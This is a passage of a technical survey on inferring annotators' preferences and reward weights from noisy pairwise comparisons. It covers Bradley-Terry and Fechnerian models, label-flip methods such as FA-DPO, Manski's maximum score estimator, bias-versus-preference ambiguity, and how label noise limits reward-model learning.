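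Experiments on gambling show why this matters for conclusions about preferences. Suppose somebody chooses between two gambles that each pay a prize or nothing, and the experimenter then divides both chances of winning by four. Expected utility theory says people value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, so the reward gap should fall to a quarter. If the noise is the same in both comparisons, log odds of 2 for choosing the preferred gamble should fall to 0.5. If they fall only to 1, either the theory is wrong or the person judged the second pair with twice the precision.

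According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Buschena and Zilberman (2000), in *Generalized Expected Utility, Heteroscedastic Error, and Path Dependence in Risky Choice*, found this kind of dependence in real choices. The data favoured more complicated theories when they assumed shared noise, but none of those theories improved on expected utility when they let the noise vary between pairs. However, a 2008 erratum to their article reports that a programming error had produced wrong numbers, some of which affect the interpretation. The original finding is therefore weak evidence about how people choose, though the ambiguity in the gambling example remains.

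Economists have also proposed specific rules for how the noise varies. Wilcox, in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, makes the spread of the noise proportional to the range of utilities among a pair's possible outcomes, so a given difference in value between the two options is harder to detect when that range is wide. This rule adds no unknowns, unlike estimating a separate noise level for every pair.

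### Training with flip rates that vary by example

Xu and colleagues account for varying noise when training language models with Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO). The method adds flips to DPO as Crowd-BT adds them to the Bradley-Terry model, but it gives a flip rate to each example instead of each annotator. A free flip rate for every example would have the same problem as a free precision for every pair, because a choice rate of 60% fits an underlying rate of 60% with no flips just as well as an underlying rate of 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%. FA-DPO therefore predicts the flip rate by logistic regression from the length of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and their implicit rewards. These features stay the same when the two answers swap places, so they can't favour either answer.

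Training alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. If the model gives a recorded label a probability of 50%, a flip rate of 20% reduces that label's influence to 60% of its value under ordinary DPO. At a flip rate of 50% the label has no influence, and at 80% the model learns from the reversed label. The flip rate matters more when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. If that probability is 10%, a flip rate of 20% leaves the label with less than a quarter of its usual influence.

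Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO mostly on simulated flips. This table shows how often each trained model gave the higher implicit reward to the better answer in clean test data.

| Model and dataset | Added flips | Ordinary DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
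| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The gains at 40% are very large, but the simulated noise suits the method. The noise program computed a flip probability from each example's features and reversed the label whenever that probability exceeded 80%. The flipped examples therefore all had similar features, so FA-DPO could learn to recognise them and reverse their labels. It was given only the lengths in these tests, but the flip rates it learned closely matched the true ones. People's mistakes are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule.

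The results without added flips are a better guide to naturally occurring errors. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with the best other method, but the model's answers beat those of the model before preference training no more often than ordinary DPO's did (66.9% against 67.0%). UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system, so these results are weak evidence about human annotators.

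Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO finds the right model with enough data if the flip rates are correct, and that it finds the right flip rates if the model is correct. Neither result covers learning both from scratch. In practice, the starting point mattered. On HH Golden with 20% flips, the same alternating schedule reached 98.6% accuracy when they trained the flip rates first and 85.0% when they didn't.

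Li and colleagues tested existing methods, chiefly RIME, the one mentioned earlier for spotting wrong labels. They trained simulated robots on comparisons of clips and reversed 10 to 40% of the labels, either at random or on particular kinds of pairs. The table gives RIME's average score over five runs when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Which labels they reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
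|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores most nearly equal | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with a combination of both properties | 369 | 295 | 156 |

For HalfCheetah and Quadruped, concentrated errors did more harm than random ones. For Walker, two of the three kinds of concentrated error did less harm than random errors, with scores about 40% higher, and the third, a combination, did about as much harm. However, the scores varied widely between runs. Reversing every label on pairs the model finds close is a harsher test than low precision, under which people judge close pairs at little better than chance. Even methods that rely only on majorities would fail if most labels on a pair were wrong.

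Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no step for finding wrong labels. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A method picked at random from the four would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than chance only on HalfCheetah.

Another experiment used real errors, made by AI models that labelled pairs of images. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of the pairs, mostly pairs of nearly identical images. A controller trained on its labels still scored −201, where zero is best, compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of errors fell at random. Mistakes on nearly identical images did little damage because the two images had almost the same value. The two larger models mislabelled 7% and 1% of the pairs, and at those rates random errors did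 less harm, although Li and colleagues ran each of those tests only once.

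## What choices reveal when less is assumed about the noise

The Bradley-Terry model, BoRaEM and FA-DPO all rely on the logistic curve, and the values they recover depend on it. A researcher who doubts the curve can assume less about the noise, but will then learn less from the choices, even from an unlimited number of them.

### One curve of unknown shape

Suppose the noise has the same distribution in every comparison, but nobody knows the distribution's shape. A person chooses X over Z 90% of the time and W over Z 99% of the time. How much larger is the reward gap between W and Z than the gap between X and Z?

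| Assumed noise | Gap at 90% | Gap at 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28 | 2.33 | 1.8 |
| Logistic | 2.20 | 4.60 | 2.1 |
| Cauchy | 3.08 | 31.8 | 10.3 |

The Cauchy distribution is a bell curve with very heavy tails, so huge errors are fairly common and mistakes are rare only when the gap is huge. The two choice rates fit all three rows equally well.

A wrong curve also makes the fitted weights depend on the questions asked. Suppose the noise is normal, accuracy and brevity count equally, and the annotator picks an answer that is one unit better on either attribute 90% of the time. At two units the rate is 99.5%. Logistic regression infers a weight of 2.2 from the one-unit questions and 2.6 from the two-unit questions. If the accuracy questions all have two-unit differences and the brevity questions all have one-unit differences, accuracy will seem to count 1.2 times as much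 as brevity. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that, with enough data, a Bradley-Terry fit approaches the choice rates closest to the true ones among those the model allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over pairs so that pairs compared more often count for more.

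Economists call a model Fechnerian, after the nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, if a single increasing function F turns every reward gap into a choice rate:

chance of choosing A = F(value of A − value of B)

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) uses this definition. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) also requires F to be symmetric, so that a gap of −1 produces as many mistakes as a gap of 1. The idea came into economics with a 1958 theorem by Gérard Debreu about when choice rates have this form.

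The definition covers careful and noisy annotators who have the same values and answer the same mixture of questions, because their pooled choice rate is an average of two logistic curves, which still increases with the gap. It also covers a logistic curve with a constant flip rate, which increases with the gap too. Both situations distort Bradley-Terry weights, but neither is a problem for a researcher who leaves the shape of F open.

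### Measuring gaps without knowing the curve

Under a Fechnerian model, a higher choice rate always means a larger gap in utility, so a researcher can rank options that nobody has compared directly. If a person chooses X over Z 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, the person prefers X to Y, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show in *Time Will Tell*.

Two comparisons with equal choice rates have equal value gaps, which lets a researcher work out the ratio between value weights. The annotator with weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for brevity chooses an answer with one extra unit of accuracy as often as an answer with two extra units of brevity. In the pooled data from careful and noisy annotators, both rates are 86%. A researcher who looks for matching rates therefore recovers the correct ratio of 2, whereas the Bradley-Terry weights gave 1.6.

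Equal gaps between options also reveal the shape of the curve that relates gaps to choice rates. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the gap between A and C is exactly twice the gap between A and B. A should then beat C 98.8% of the time under logistic noise and 99.5% under normal noise. Telling these apart would take about a thousand answers. But a small set of options may not contain equal gaps. If the rates are 90% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 97% for A over C, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, but it could be slightly larger or a hundred times larger, because some increasing curve fits the rates in either case.

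Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, a preprint on training language models, shows that enough variety removes this ambiguity. Suppose two sets of rewards, each with its own curve, predict the same choices. Then every gap in one set is an increasing function m of the corresponding gap in the other. In both sets, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so

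m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

If gaps of every size occur, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation multiply every gap by the same constant. The two sets of rewards can then differ only by a scale factor and a separate constant added to each prompt's rewards. The argument relies on prompts with at least three possible answers, where people might compare any two of the three.

Kallus limits how far the model may move in total from the starting model, so doubling every reward leaves the best model unchanged. The unknown scale would matter if the developer instead weighed the reward against a penalty for moving. For each candidate model, one of his methods finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the recorded choices, then keeps the candidate with the best overall fit. This follows an idea that the econometrician Stephen Cosslett published in 1983. Kallus proves that the method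 leads to the right model with enough data, if that model is among the candidates and some technical conditions hold. He presents his experiments, on simulated data and on the language model Qwen3, as a proof of concept.

Still, no single curve of any shape can explain the choices between Paris and Rome, because the same €10 gap decided one comparison and barely affected the other.

### Relying on majorities

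To allow for cases like this, a researcher can let the noise have a different shape and spread in every comparison, and assume only that the person chooses the better option more than half the time. This assumption holds whenever each pair's noise is symmetric around zero. If the person chooses X over Y more than half the time, then X is the better option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace the principle to a 1977 paper by the econometrician Charles Manski and, in a closely related form, to the psychologist Ward Edwards in 1954.

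Ranking the answers by majority choice gives the correct order (A, B, C) in the three-answer case where the Bradley-Terry fit put B first. The fit was wrong because B beat C by a large margin, but a majority counts the same whether it is 60% or 88%.

For the same reason, if X beats Z by a larger margin than Y does, the researcher can no longer conclude that X is better than Y. Y may just be harder to compare with Z. To rank X above Y without comparing them directly, the researcher needs a chain of majorities, such as X over V and V over Y.

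An annotator's usual choices can still reveal more than a ranking of the options if the options vary in their attributes. Suppose the annotator usually prefers one extra unit of accuracy to 1.8 of brevity, but usually prefers 2.2 extra units of brevity to one of accuracy. The accuracy weight must then be between 1.8 and 2.2 times the brevity weight, and further trade-offs can narrow the range towards 2. This works even for the annotator who judged accuracy less precisely than brevity, whose estimated Bradley-Terry weights were 0.8 for accuracy and 1 for brevity. Low precision brings the annotator's choices closer to 50% without changing which option they usually choose.

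### The maximum score estimator

Manski turned this idea into a method in 1975. His maximum score estimator looks for the weights that agree with as many recorded choices as possible:

score = number of comparisons in which the chosen option has the higher value under the candidate weights

Doubling all the weights doesn't change the score, so the researcher fixes their overall size, usually by making their squares add up to one. For our annotator, the weights would then be 0.89 for accuracy and 0.45 for brevity. These numbers give the direction of the value weights, which determines every ratio between them but not how strongly the annotator cares.

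*Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) summarises the conditions Manski gave in 1985 under which unlimited data determine this direction. The noise must have a median of zero whatever the attributes of the two options, so that it is equally likely to favour either one. The attributes must vary separately, and at least one that matters to the person must vary continuously over a wide range.

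Choices may not reveal the exact weight of each attribute unless there is continuous variation. Suppose answers are either correct or incorrect and either short or long. The only trade-off is between a correct long answer and an incorrect short one. If the annotator usually chooses the correct answer, accuracy counts for more than brevity, but it could count for twice or twenty times as much. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) notes that discrete attributes generally leave a range of possible weights, however much data there is.

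The estimator also converges slowly. When one option is clearly better, every plausible set of weights predicts the same choice, so the comparison doesn't help to distinguish them. Only trade-offs close to an even split can show where the annotator switches, and the answers to those comparisons are the noisiest. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the count of correctly predicted choices with a smooth function, which under extra smoothness conditions gives the faster rate reported in *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020).

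| Method | Error shrinks in proportion to | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, if the curve is right | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Smoothed maximum score | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much | 316 times as much |
| Maximum score | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |

Even estimating the size of the error is difficult. Statisticians often use the bootstrap, which refits a model to random resamples of the data and measures how much the results vary. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) warns that the ordinary bootstrap can behave erratically for this estimator. In the preprint *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues replace the count with a smooth, single-peaked function and find conditions under which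 the estimator regains the usual square-root rate, though they acknowledge that these conditions are not trivial. So for a small dataset, logistic regression may come closer to the true weights even if its curve is somewhat wrong.

Choices can sometimes refute the assumption that most responses to each pair favour the better option. If majorities favour A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one majority must favour the worse option. The absence of such cycles doesn't prove the assumption, because a person who usually chose the worse option in every pair wouldn't produce any either.

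### Noise of any kind

The better option may not win a majority of comparisons. Suppose Y is better than X by 1, and the noise either adds 2 to X's advantage or subtracts 6 from it. The person then picks X whenever the noise adds 2, so Y loses most comparisons if that happens more than half the time.

| Noise | Probability | X's advantage, including noise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 75% | −1 + 2 = +1 | X |
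| −6 | 25% | −1 − 6 = −7 | Y |

Suppose option X is worse than option Y by less than 2, and noise adds 2 to X's advantage 75% of the time and subtracts 6 the other 25%. The noise averages zero, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, but the person chooses X 75% of the time. Someone whose noise is logistic with a precision of 1 would choose X equally often if X were better by 1.1. Repeating the comparison can't distinguish these two people, because each choice shows only whether X's advantage was positive after the noise was added.

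The same construction works for any choice rate between 0 and 100% and any true gap. Call the choice rate p. Let X's advantage be a with probability p and −b otherwise, where a and b are positive. The true gap is then the average advantage:

true gap = p × a − (1 − p) × b

By making a large, we can make the gap as positive as we like, and by making b large, we can make it as negative as we like. The choice rate stays at p throughout. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require noise without gaps in its distribution, but smoothing the two outcomes and adjusting them slightly gives the same result.)

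Comparing more options doesn't help, because each pair can have its own noise. We can assign any values to the options and then choose noise for each pair that reproduces the observed choice rate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore conclude, in the 2021 journal version of *Time Will Tell*, that choices reveal no preferences without an assumption about the noise distribution. They describe this result as well known among specialists. Their own contribution is showing that response times can replace some of these assumptions.

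### Is such noise plausible?

The noise in this example can't come from adding independent errors with the same distribution to X and Y, because the difference between two such errors is always symmetric. The errors about X have to differ in some way from the errors about Y. For example, X might be a fluent answer with a serious flaw that the annotator usually misses. But for the noise to average zero, the annotator would also have to overreact when they notice the flaw. If they miss it most of the time and judge it correctly otherwise, their errors all favour X, which is a bias.

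The pattern is much less strange in a population, because a minority's strong preference can outweigh the majority's mild one, as with the anonymous labels. For example, X could be a joke that most people find slightly funnier than the alternative but a minority find deeply offensive.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that asymmetric noise can also arise naturally within one person. In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The person values an amount x at x^α, and because their attitude to risk varies, α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. They prefer the lottery only when α is above 1, so they choose it 40% of the time. The lottery's value can rise as high as 3.3 but can't fall below 0.17, and it averages 1.05, while the sure payment is always worth 1. The person therefore usually turns down the option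 that is worth slightly more to them on average.

This conclusion depends on treating the sure payment as worth 1 on every occasion. If we instead fix the value of winning 20 at 1 on every occasion, the choices stay the same, but the lottery is always worth 0.05 and the sure payment averages 0.096. The sure payment is then better on average as well as chosen more often. We had the same problem in choosing a common unit for Ann and Ben, but here the values belong to one person at different times.

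A sceptic could also define preference by the median advantage instead of the average. In the example with X and Y, the median of X's advantage is +1, so X would be preferred, and the majority of choices would reveal this by definition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might want to recover a summary other than the average, though they see no obvious reason to. With medians, though, A's advantage over C need not equal the sum of A's advantage over B and B's over C. A person could therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of values for the three options would match. The average avoids such cycles, but choices don't reveal it without assumptions that restrict the noise.

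### Should a bias count as a preference?

So far we have assumed that errors have a mean or median of zero. People also make systematic errors, such as the habit, mentioned earlier, of choosing concise answers. Suppose this habit accounts for 0.6 of our annotator's fitted brevity weight of 1, and how much they value brevity accounts for the other 0.4. They would choose equally often between one extra unit of accuracy and two extra units of brevity, so matching rates, majorities and the Bradley-Terry model would all give a weight ratio of 2. Without the habit, the annotator would want five units of brevity in exchange for one of accuracy.

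In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that watching such a person in more situations can't resolve this kind of ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would add nothing.

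Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reliably identify their values, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that they are perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did, mistakes included. A third is that they wanted the opposite and failed every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these are close to the shortest explanations, measured by the length of a computer program that describes the planner and the reward, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation barely changes its length, so a sensible account of a person's values is about as simple as one in which the values are reversed and the person always acts against them.

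Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with a less formal argument, that a sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state the size of the effect for each product and perhaps for each person.

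People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and hope that a few of these would be enough for a machine to infer preferences too. The maximum score method makes one such assumption, that people usually choose the better option. This rules out the reversed explanation, but it isn't enough to determine whether the annotator's habit of choosing shorter answers is a bias.

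One answer is to count everything that affects choices as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a useful approximation in economics, but point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail. We could instead ask whether the person would stand by the choice after learning what influenced it. Few annotators would defend choosing an answer because it came first. It is harder to predict whether they would defend choosing one because it was short, and their response may depend on how we ask. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which gambles it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one side.

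Whether the 0.6 is habit or value makes no difference when predicting the annotator's next choice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, compares the two interpretations to physical theories that make identical predictions. The difference matters once a developer trains a model to act on the annotator's behalf. With a brevity weight of 1, the model will give up one unit of accuracy, worth 2, to gain three units of brevity, worth 3. If the 0.6 is habit, those three units are worth only 1.2 to the annotator, so the trade makes the answer worse.

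## How label noise limits recovery from a finite number of comparisons

A developer can't learn from more labels whether an annotator's taste for short answers is a habit or a value. Suppose we set that problem aside and assume the standard model is right, so that the noise is logistic and its precision is known and the same in every comparison. With unlimited labels, the developer would then recover every reward gap exactly. With a finite number, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how noisy the annotator is.

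### How much one label reveals about a gap

Suppose the annotator compares the same two answers n times, independently. The share of labels that favour the better answer estimates the choice rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To turn this into an error in the reward gap, the researcher divides it by the slope of the logistic curve, which is how fast p rises as the gap grows:

slope = precision × p(1 − p)

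Statisticians usually do this calculation with Fisher information, which is the squared slope divided by the variance of one label:

Fisher information = (precision × p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = precision² × p(1 − p)

Xing gives the same expression. A label is more informative if a small change in the gap would noticeably change the choice rate, and less informative if the label would vary a lot anyway. The information from independent labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

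The table applies this to a gap of 1. The last column instead gives the number of labels a majority vote needs to pick the better answer at least 95% of the time.

| Precision | Chance of choosing the better answer | Expected mistakes in 100 labels | Standard error of the gap after 100 labels | Labels needed for the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38 | 0.41 | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 | 0.23 | 11 |
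| 2.4 | 92% | 8 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 1.5 | 1 |

At precision 0.5, a gap of 1 raises the choice rate only from 50% to 62%. With 100 labels, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 5 percentage points.

At precision 10, gaps of 1 and 3 would both almost always produce 100 unanimous labels, so the researcher can't tell them apart. The standard error of 1.5 understates the uncertainty, because 99.5% of samples would contain no mistakes and so give no finite estimate. (At precision 5, this happens in about half of samples.) But unanimous labels leave little doubt about which answer is better, and at precision 10 a single label is enough to tell.

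The standard error is smallest when the precision is 2.4 divided by the gap. At that precision, the annotator chooses the better answer 92% of the time, whatever the gap. If the researcher doesn't know the precision, they can estimate only the product of the precision and the gap from the same labels.

### How many labels it takes to find the better answer

Developers often need to know only which answer is better. Xing derives a minimum number of labels for this by asking how hard it is to distinguish a gap of a given size from an equal gap in the other direction. Any method that keeps the chance of a wrong verdict below some limit, in either case, needs at least

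labels ≥ 4 × (1 − 2 × chance of error)² / (precision × gap)²

For a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is about 13 labels at precision 1 and about 207 at precision 0.25, so dividing precision by four multiplies the minimum by sixteen.

These lower bounds are fairly loose. Majority voting, the best possible method for this problem, needs about 45 labels at precision 1 and 690 at precision 0.25, a ratio still close to sixteen.

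The square in the formula affects how a developer should spend an annotation budget. Suppose giving annotators three times as long per question would double their precision. For a gap of 1, raising precision from 0.25 to 0.5 makes each label 3.8 times as informative about the gap, so the extra time is worthwhile. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes each label only 2.1 times as informative, so the developer would measure the gap better by collecting more of the quick labels. But if the goal is to find out which answer is better, the slower labels would still take slightly less time in total, because a majority vote would need three of them instead of eleven quick ones.

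Xing also gives a bound for choosing among many candidate reward functions. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much two candidates can disagree about a label, and adds up the largest possible disagreement over all the labels:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (total disagreement + ln 2) / ln(number of candidates)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, and none of them implies a gap above 0.5 for any pair the annotator sees. To identify the right one with at most a 5% chance of error, the researcher needs at least 48 labels at precision 1 and about 750 at precision 0.25. The bound holds even if the researcher chooses each question based on earlier answers.

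### Why an even split may contain no information

The Fisher information in a label depends on both p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given answer wins, and the square of the precision. The term p(1 − p) is largest when both answers are equally likely to win, which is also when the label is hardest to predict and its entropy reaches the maximum of one bit. But if the precision is zero, every label is a fair coin toss, with one bit of entropy and no information about the answers.

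Suppose one answer is better than the other by 1 and is equally likely to appear first or second. Over many such pairs, half of the labels favour the first answer whatever the annotator's precision, so each label's entropy is always one bit. But the information a label gives about which answer is better falls from 0.999 bits at precision 10 to 0.16 bits at precision 1 and 0.002 bits at precision 0.1.

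If 100 votes on a pair of answers split evenly, the estimated gap between them is zero, with a standard error of 0.2 at precision 1. At precision 0.1 the standard error is 2, so one answer could easily be much better than the other. An even split is evidence that two answers are equally good only if the annotator would have noticed a difference.

In the experiment with rotated bars, Xing found that one label carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Either bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so a vote for the left bar was about as likely when the difference was large as when it was small. Estimating the size of the difference takes repeated labels on the same pair, which agree more often when the difference is large.

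### Which comparisons reveal the value weights

A reward model has to estimate weights that all the answers share, not just the gap between two of them. If two answers differ only in accuracy, a label's information about the accuracy weight is

precision² × p(1 − p) × (difference in accuracy)²

The last factor means that close calls aren't always the best questions. For the annotator with an accuracy weight of 2 and a precision of 1, 100 labels give these results:

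| Difference in accuracy | Chance of choosing the more accurate answer | Standard error of the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 3.0 |

Differences of 0.1 produce the least predictable labels, but the annotator's choices would hardly change if accuracy mattered twice as much.

With several attributes, the information forms a matrix. For a comparison with attribute differences d₁ and d₂, the diagonal entries are precision² × p(1 − p) × d₁² and precision² × p(1 − p) × d₂², and both off-diagonal entries are precision² × p(1 − p) × d₁d₂. The researcher adds the matrices for all comparisons and inverts the total. The diagonal of the result contains the squared standard errors of the weights.

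We could collect 200 labels from our annotator, whose brevity weight is 1, in two ways. In the trade-off comparisons, one answer is one unit more accurate and the other is two units briefer.

| Comparisons | Standard error, accuracy weight | Standard error, brevity weight | Standard error, ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on accuracy alone, 100 on brevity alone | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 100 trade-offs, 100 on brevity alone | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

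Compared with questions about plain improvements, questions about trade-offs leave the accuracy weight less certain but make its ratio to the brevity weight much more certain. They are therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know how many units of brevity the annotator would give up for one unit of accuracy, provided that they are no harder to judge.

Asking only about this trade-off would be a mistake, because the annotator would choose each option about half the time. That split fits an accuracy weight about twice the brevity weight, but it also fits an annotator who cares about neither accuracy nor brevity.

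In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use the information matrix to choose which pairs annotators should label. They pick a set of pairs that gives the matrix a large determinant, a criterion called D-optimality, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The determinant is 206 for the first design in the table, 492 for the second, and zero for 200 copies of the trade-off. Entropy sampling, which selects the pairs with the least predictable labels, would still choose those 200 copies.

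The matrix depends on p, and therefore on the weights the researcher is trying to learn. Shen and colleagues use the current model's estimates and choose comparisons again after each round of labelling. They treat the last layer of a neural network as the weights and the layer before it as the attributes. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets and three language models, and report that two methods from classical experimental design performed best and most consistently.

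*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 preprint, tested how the similarity of paired answers affects reward models. The researchers used an existing reward model to score ten answers to each request, then trained new reward models on comparisons of either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and worst. Models trained on the middle-ranked pairs were often no help in selecting better answers. Comparing answers to different requests helped substantially when the pairs were this similar, but made little difference when they were already diverse.

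This seems to conflict with their own theory, which recommends pairs that are relatively close in reward because lopsided comparisons measure gaps poorly. But the middle-ranked answers were probably similar in most respects. Comparisons are far more informative when two answers are close in reward because each has large advantages over the other.

### Predicting choices without knowing the weights

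A researcher can predict an annotator's choices well and still know little about their weights. Suppose 190 of the 200 comparisons are between an ordinary answer and one that is a unit more accurate and a unit briefer, and the other 10 vary accuracy alone. The standard error is then about 1 for each weight but only 0.34 for their sum. The researcher can predict the common kind of comparison well because the better answer wins between 93 and 97% of the time for any sum within one standard error. But when one answer is a unit more accurate and the other is a unit briefer, the choice depends on the difference between the weights. The true difference is 1 and its standard error is 2, so the researcher barely knows which answer the annotator would prefer.

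Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove how much the two goals can differ. They assume nonnegative weights that add up to one. Without noise, the number of labels needed to predict which option a person prefers grows only modestly with the number of attributes and the accuracy required, for any mix of comparisons.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even then. If one option in every pair is better on every attribute, a noiseless person always chooses it, whether accuracy has all the weight or brevity does. Logistic noise can remove this obstacle. Ge and colleagues build on a result by Zhu and others, who showed that the weights can be recovered efficiently under the Bradley-Terry model if the attributes vary enough in every direction.

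For prediction, noise has the opposite effect. Ge and colleagues count a prediction as wrong if it picks the worse option, however small the difference. A dataset could consist entirely of near-ties, and at precision 1 a majority vote needs about 108,000 labels to settle a gap of 0.01 with a 5% chance of error. So no modest number of labels is enough for every possible mix of comparisons. Mistakes on such pairs are minor, though, because the worse option is only 0.01 worse.

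They also prove that prediction becomes efficient again when the attributes are spread out smoothly enough to make near-ties rare. The result covers both normal and logistic noise. The printed proof doesn't bound the share of near-ties correctly, but applying the same assumptions to the reward gap itself gives a valid bound.

A researcher who can choose the questions can avoid uninformative pairs. With two attributes and no noise, accuracy's share of the total weight lies between 0 and 1. Each well-chosen trade-off question halves that range, so seven questions narrow it to less than 0.01. When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and use the majority answer. Answers to the last questions split almost evenly, so those questions need the most repetition, and halving the final error takes about four times as many repeats. Their method also requires pairs with any desired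 combination of attribute differences, which is easier to arrange for hypothetical patients than for essays.

### Experiments with noisier labels

Researchers have tested how much noise harms reward models by training them on simulated labels and varying the precision. In the experiments below, the labels follow the logistic model with one shared precision, so the results show the harm from noise when that model is correct, but not whether it describes human annotators.

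Sun and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with more than 12,000 training runs across six language models, two datasets and five random seeds. Existing reward models simulated the annotators. One set of runs used 40,000 labels at precisions of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 3, 5 and 10, with the share of wrong labels falling from 38% at the lowest precision to 5% at the highest. They evaluated each trained reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers to new requests and scoring its picks with the original reward model.

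Experiments compared Bradley-Terry training with simpler classifiers, which look at one answer at a time, predict whether it won its comparison, and use the predicted log odds as its score. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as errors became more common. At precision 1, the classifiers did consistently better across the range from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

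Bradley-Terry did worse than the classifiers even though the data followed its assumptions. This can happen when data are limited and noisy, because a method with the right form can have larger random errors than a cruder one. It happened to BoRaEM when it estimated each worker's precision from four answers. The evaluation also gave no credit for getting the size of gaps right, since picking the best of 500 answers requires only a ranking. The classifiers' success is therefore not evidence that they recover values better.

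Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint, ask how much a developer can gain from M comparisons. Their upper bound is easy to see in a simplified setting where the rewards of different answers are independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. If every answer is relevant to every request, the largest possible gain is

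√(2 × ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations

The ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Limiting how far the trained model may move from its starting point can lower the ceiling further.

The upper limit on the gain is the same with and without noise. Aouad and colleagues prove that the achievable gain still grows at the same rate under logistic noise, though the guaranteed share of the limit depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of rewards. Their proof compares every answer in a chosen set with every other, so the noise averages out in each answer's win rate.

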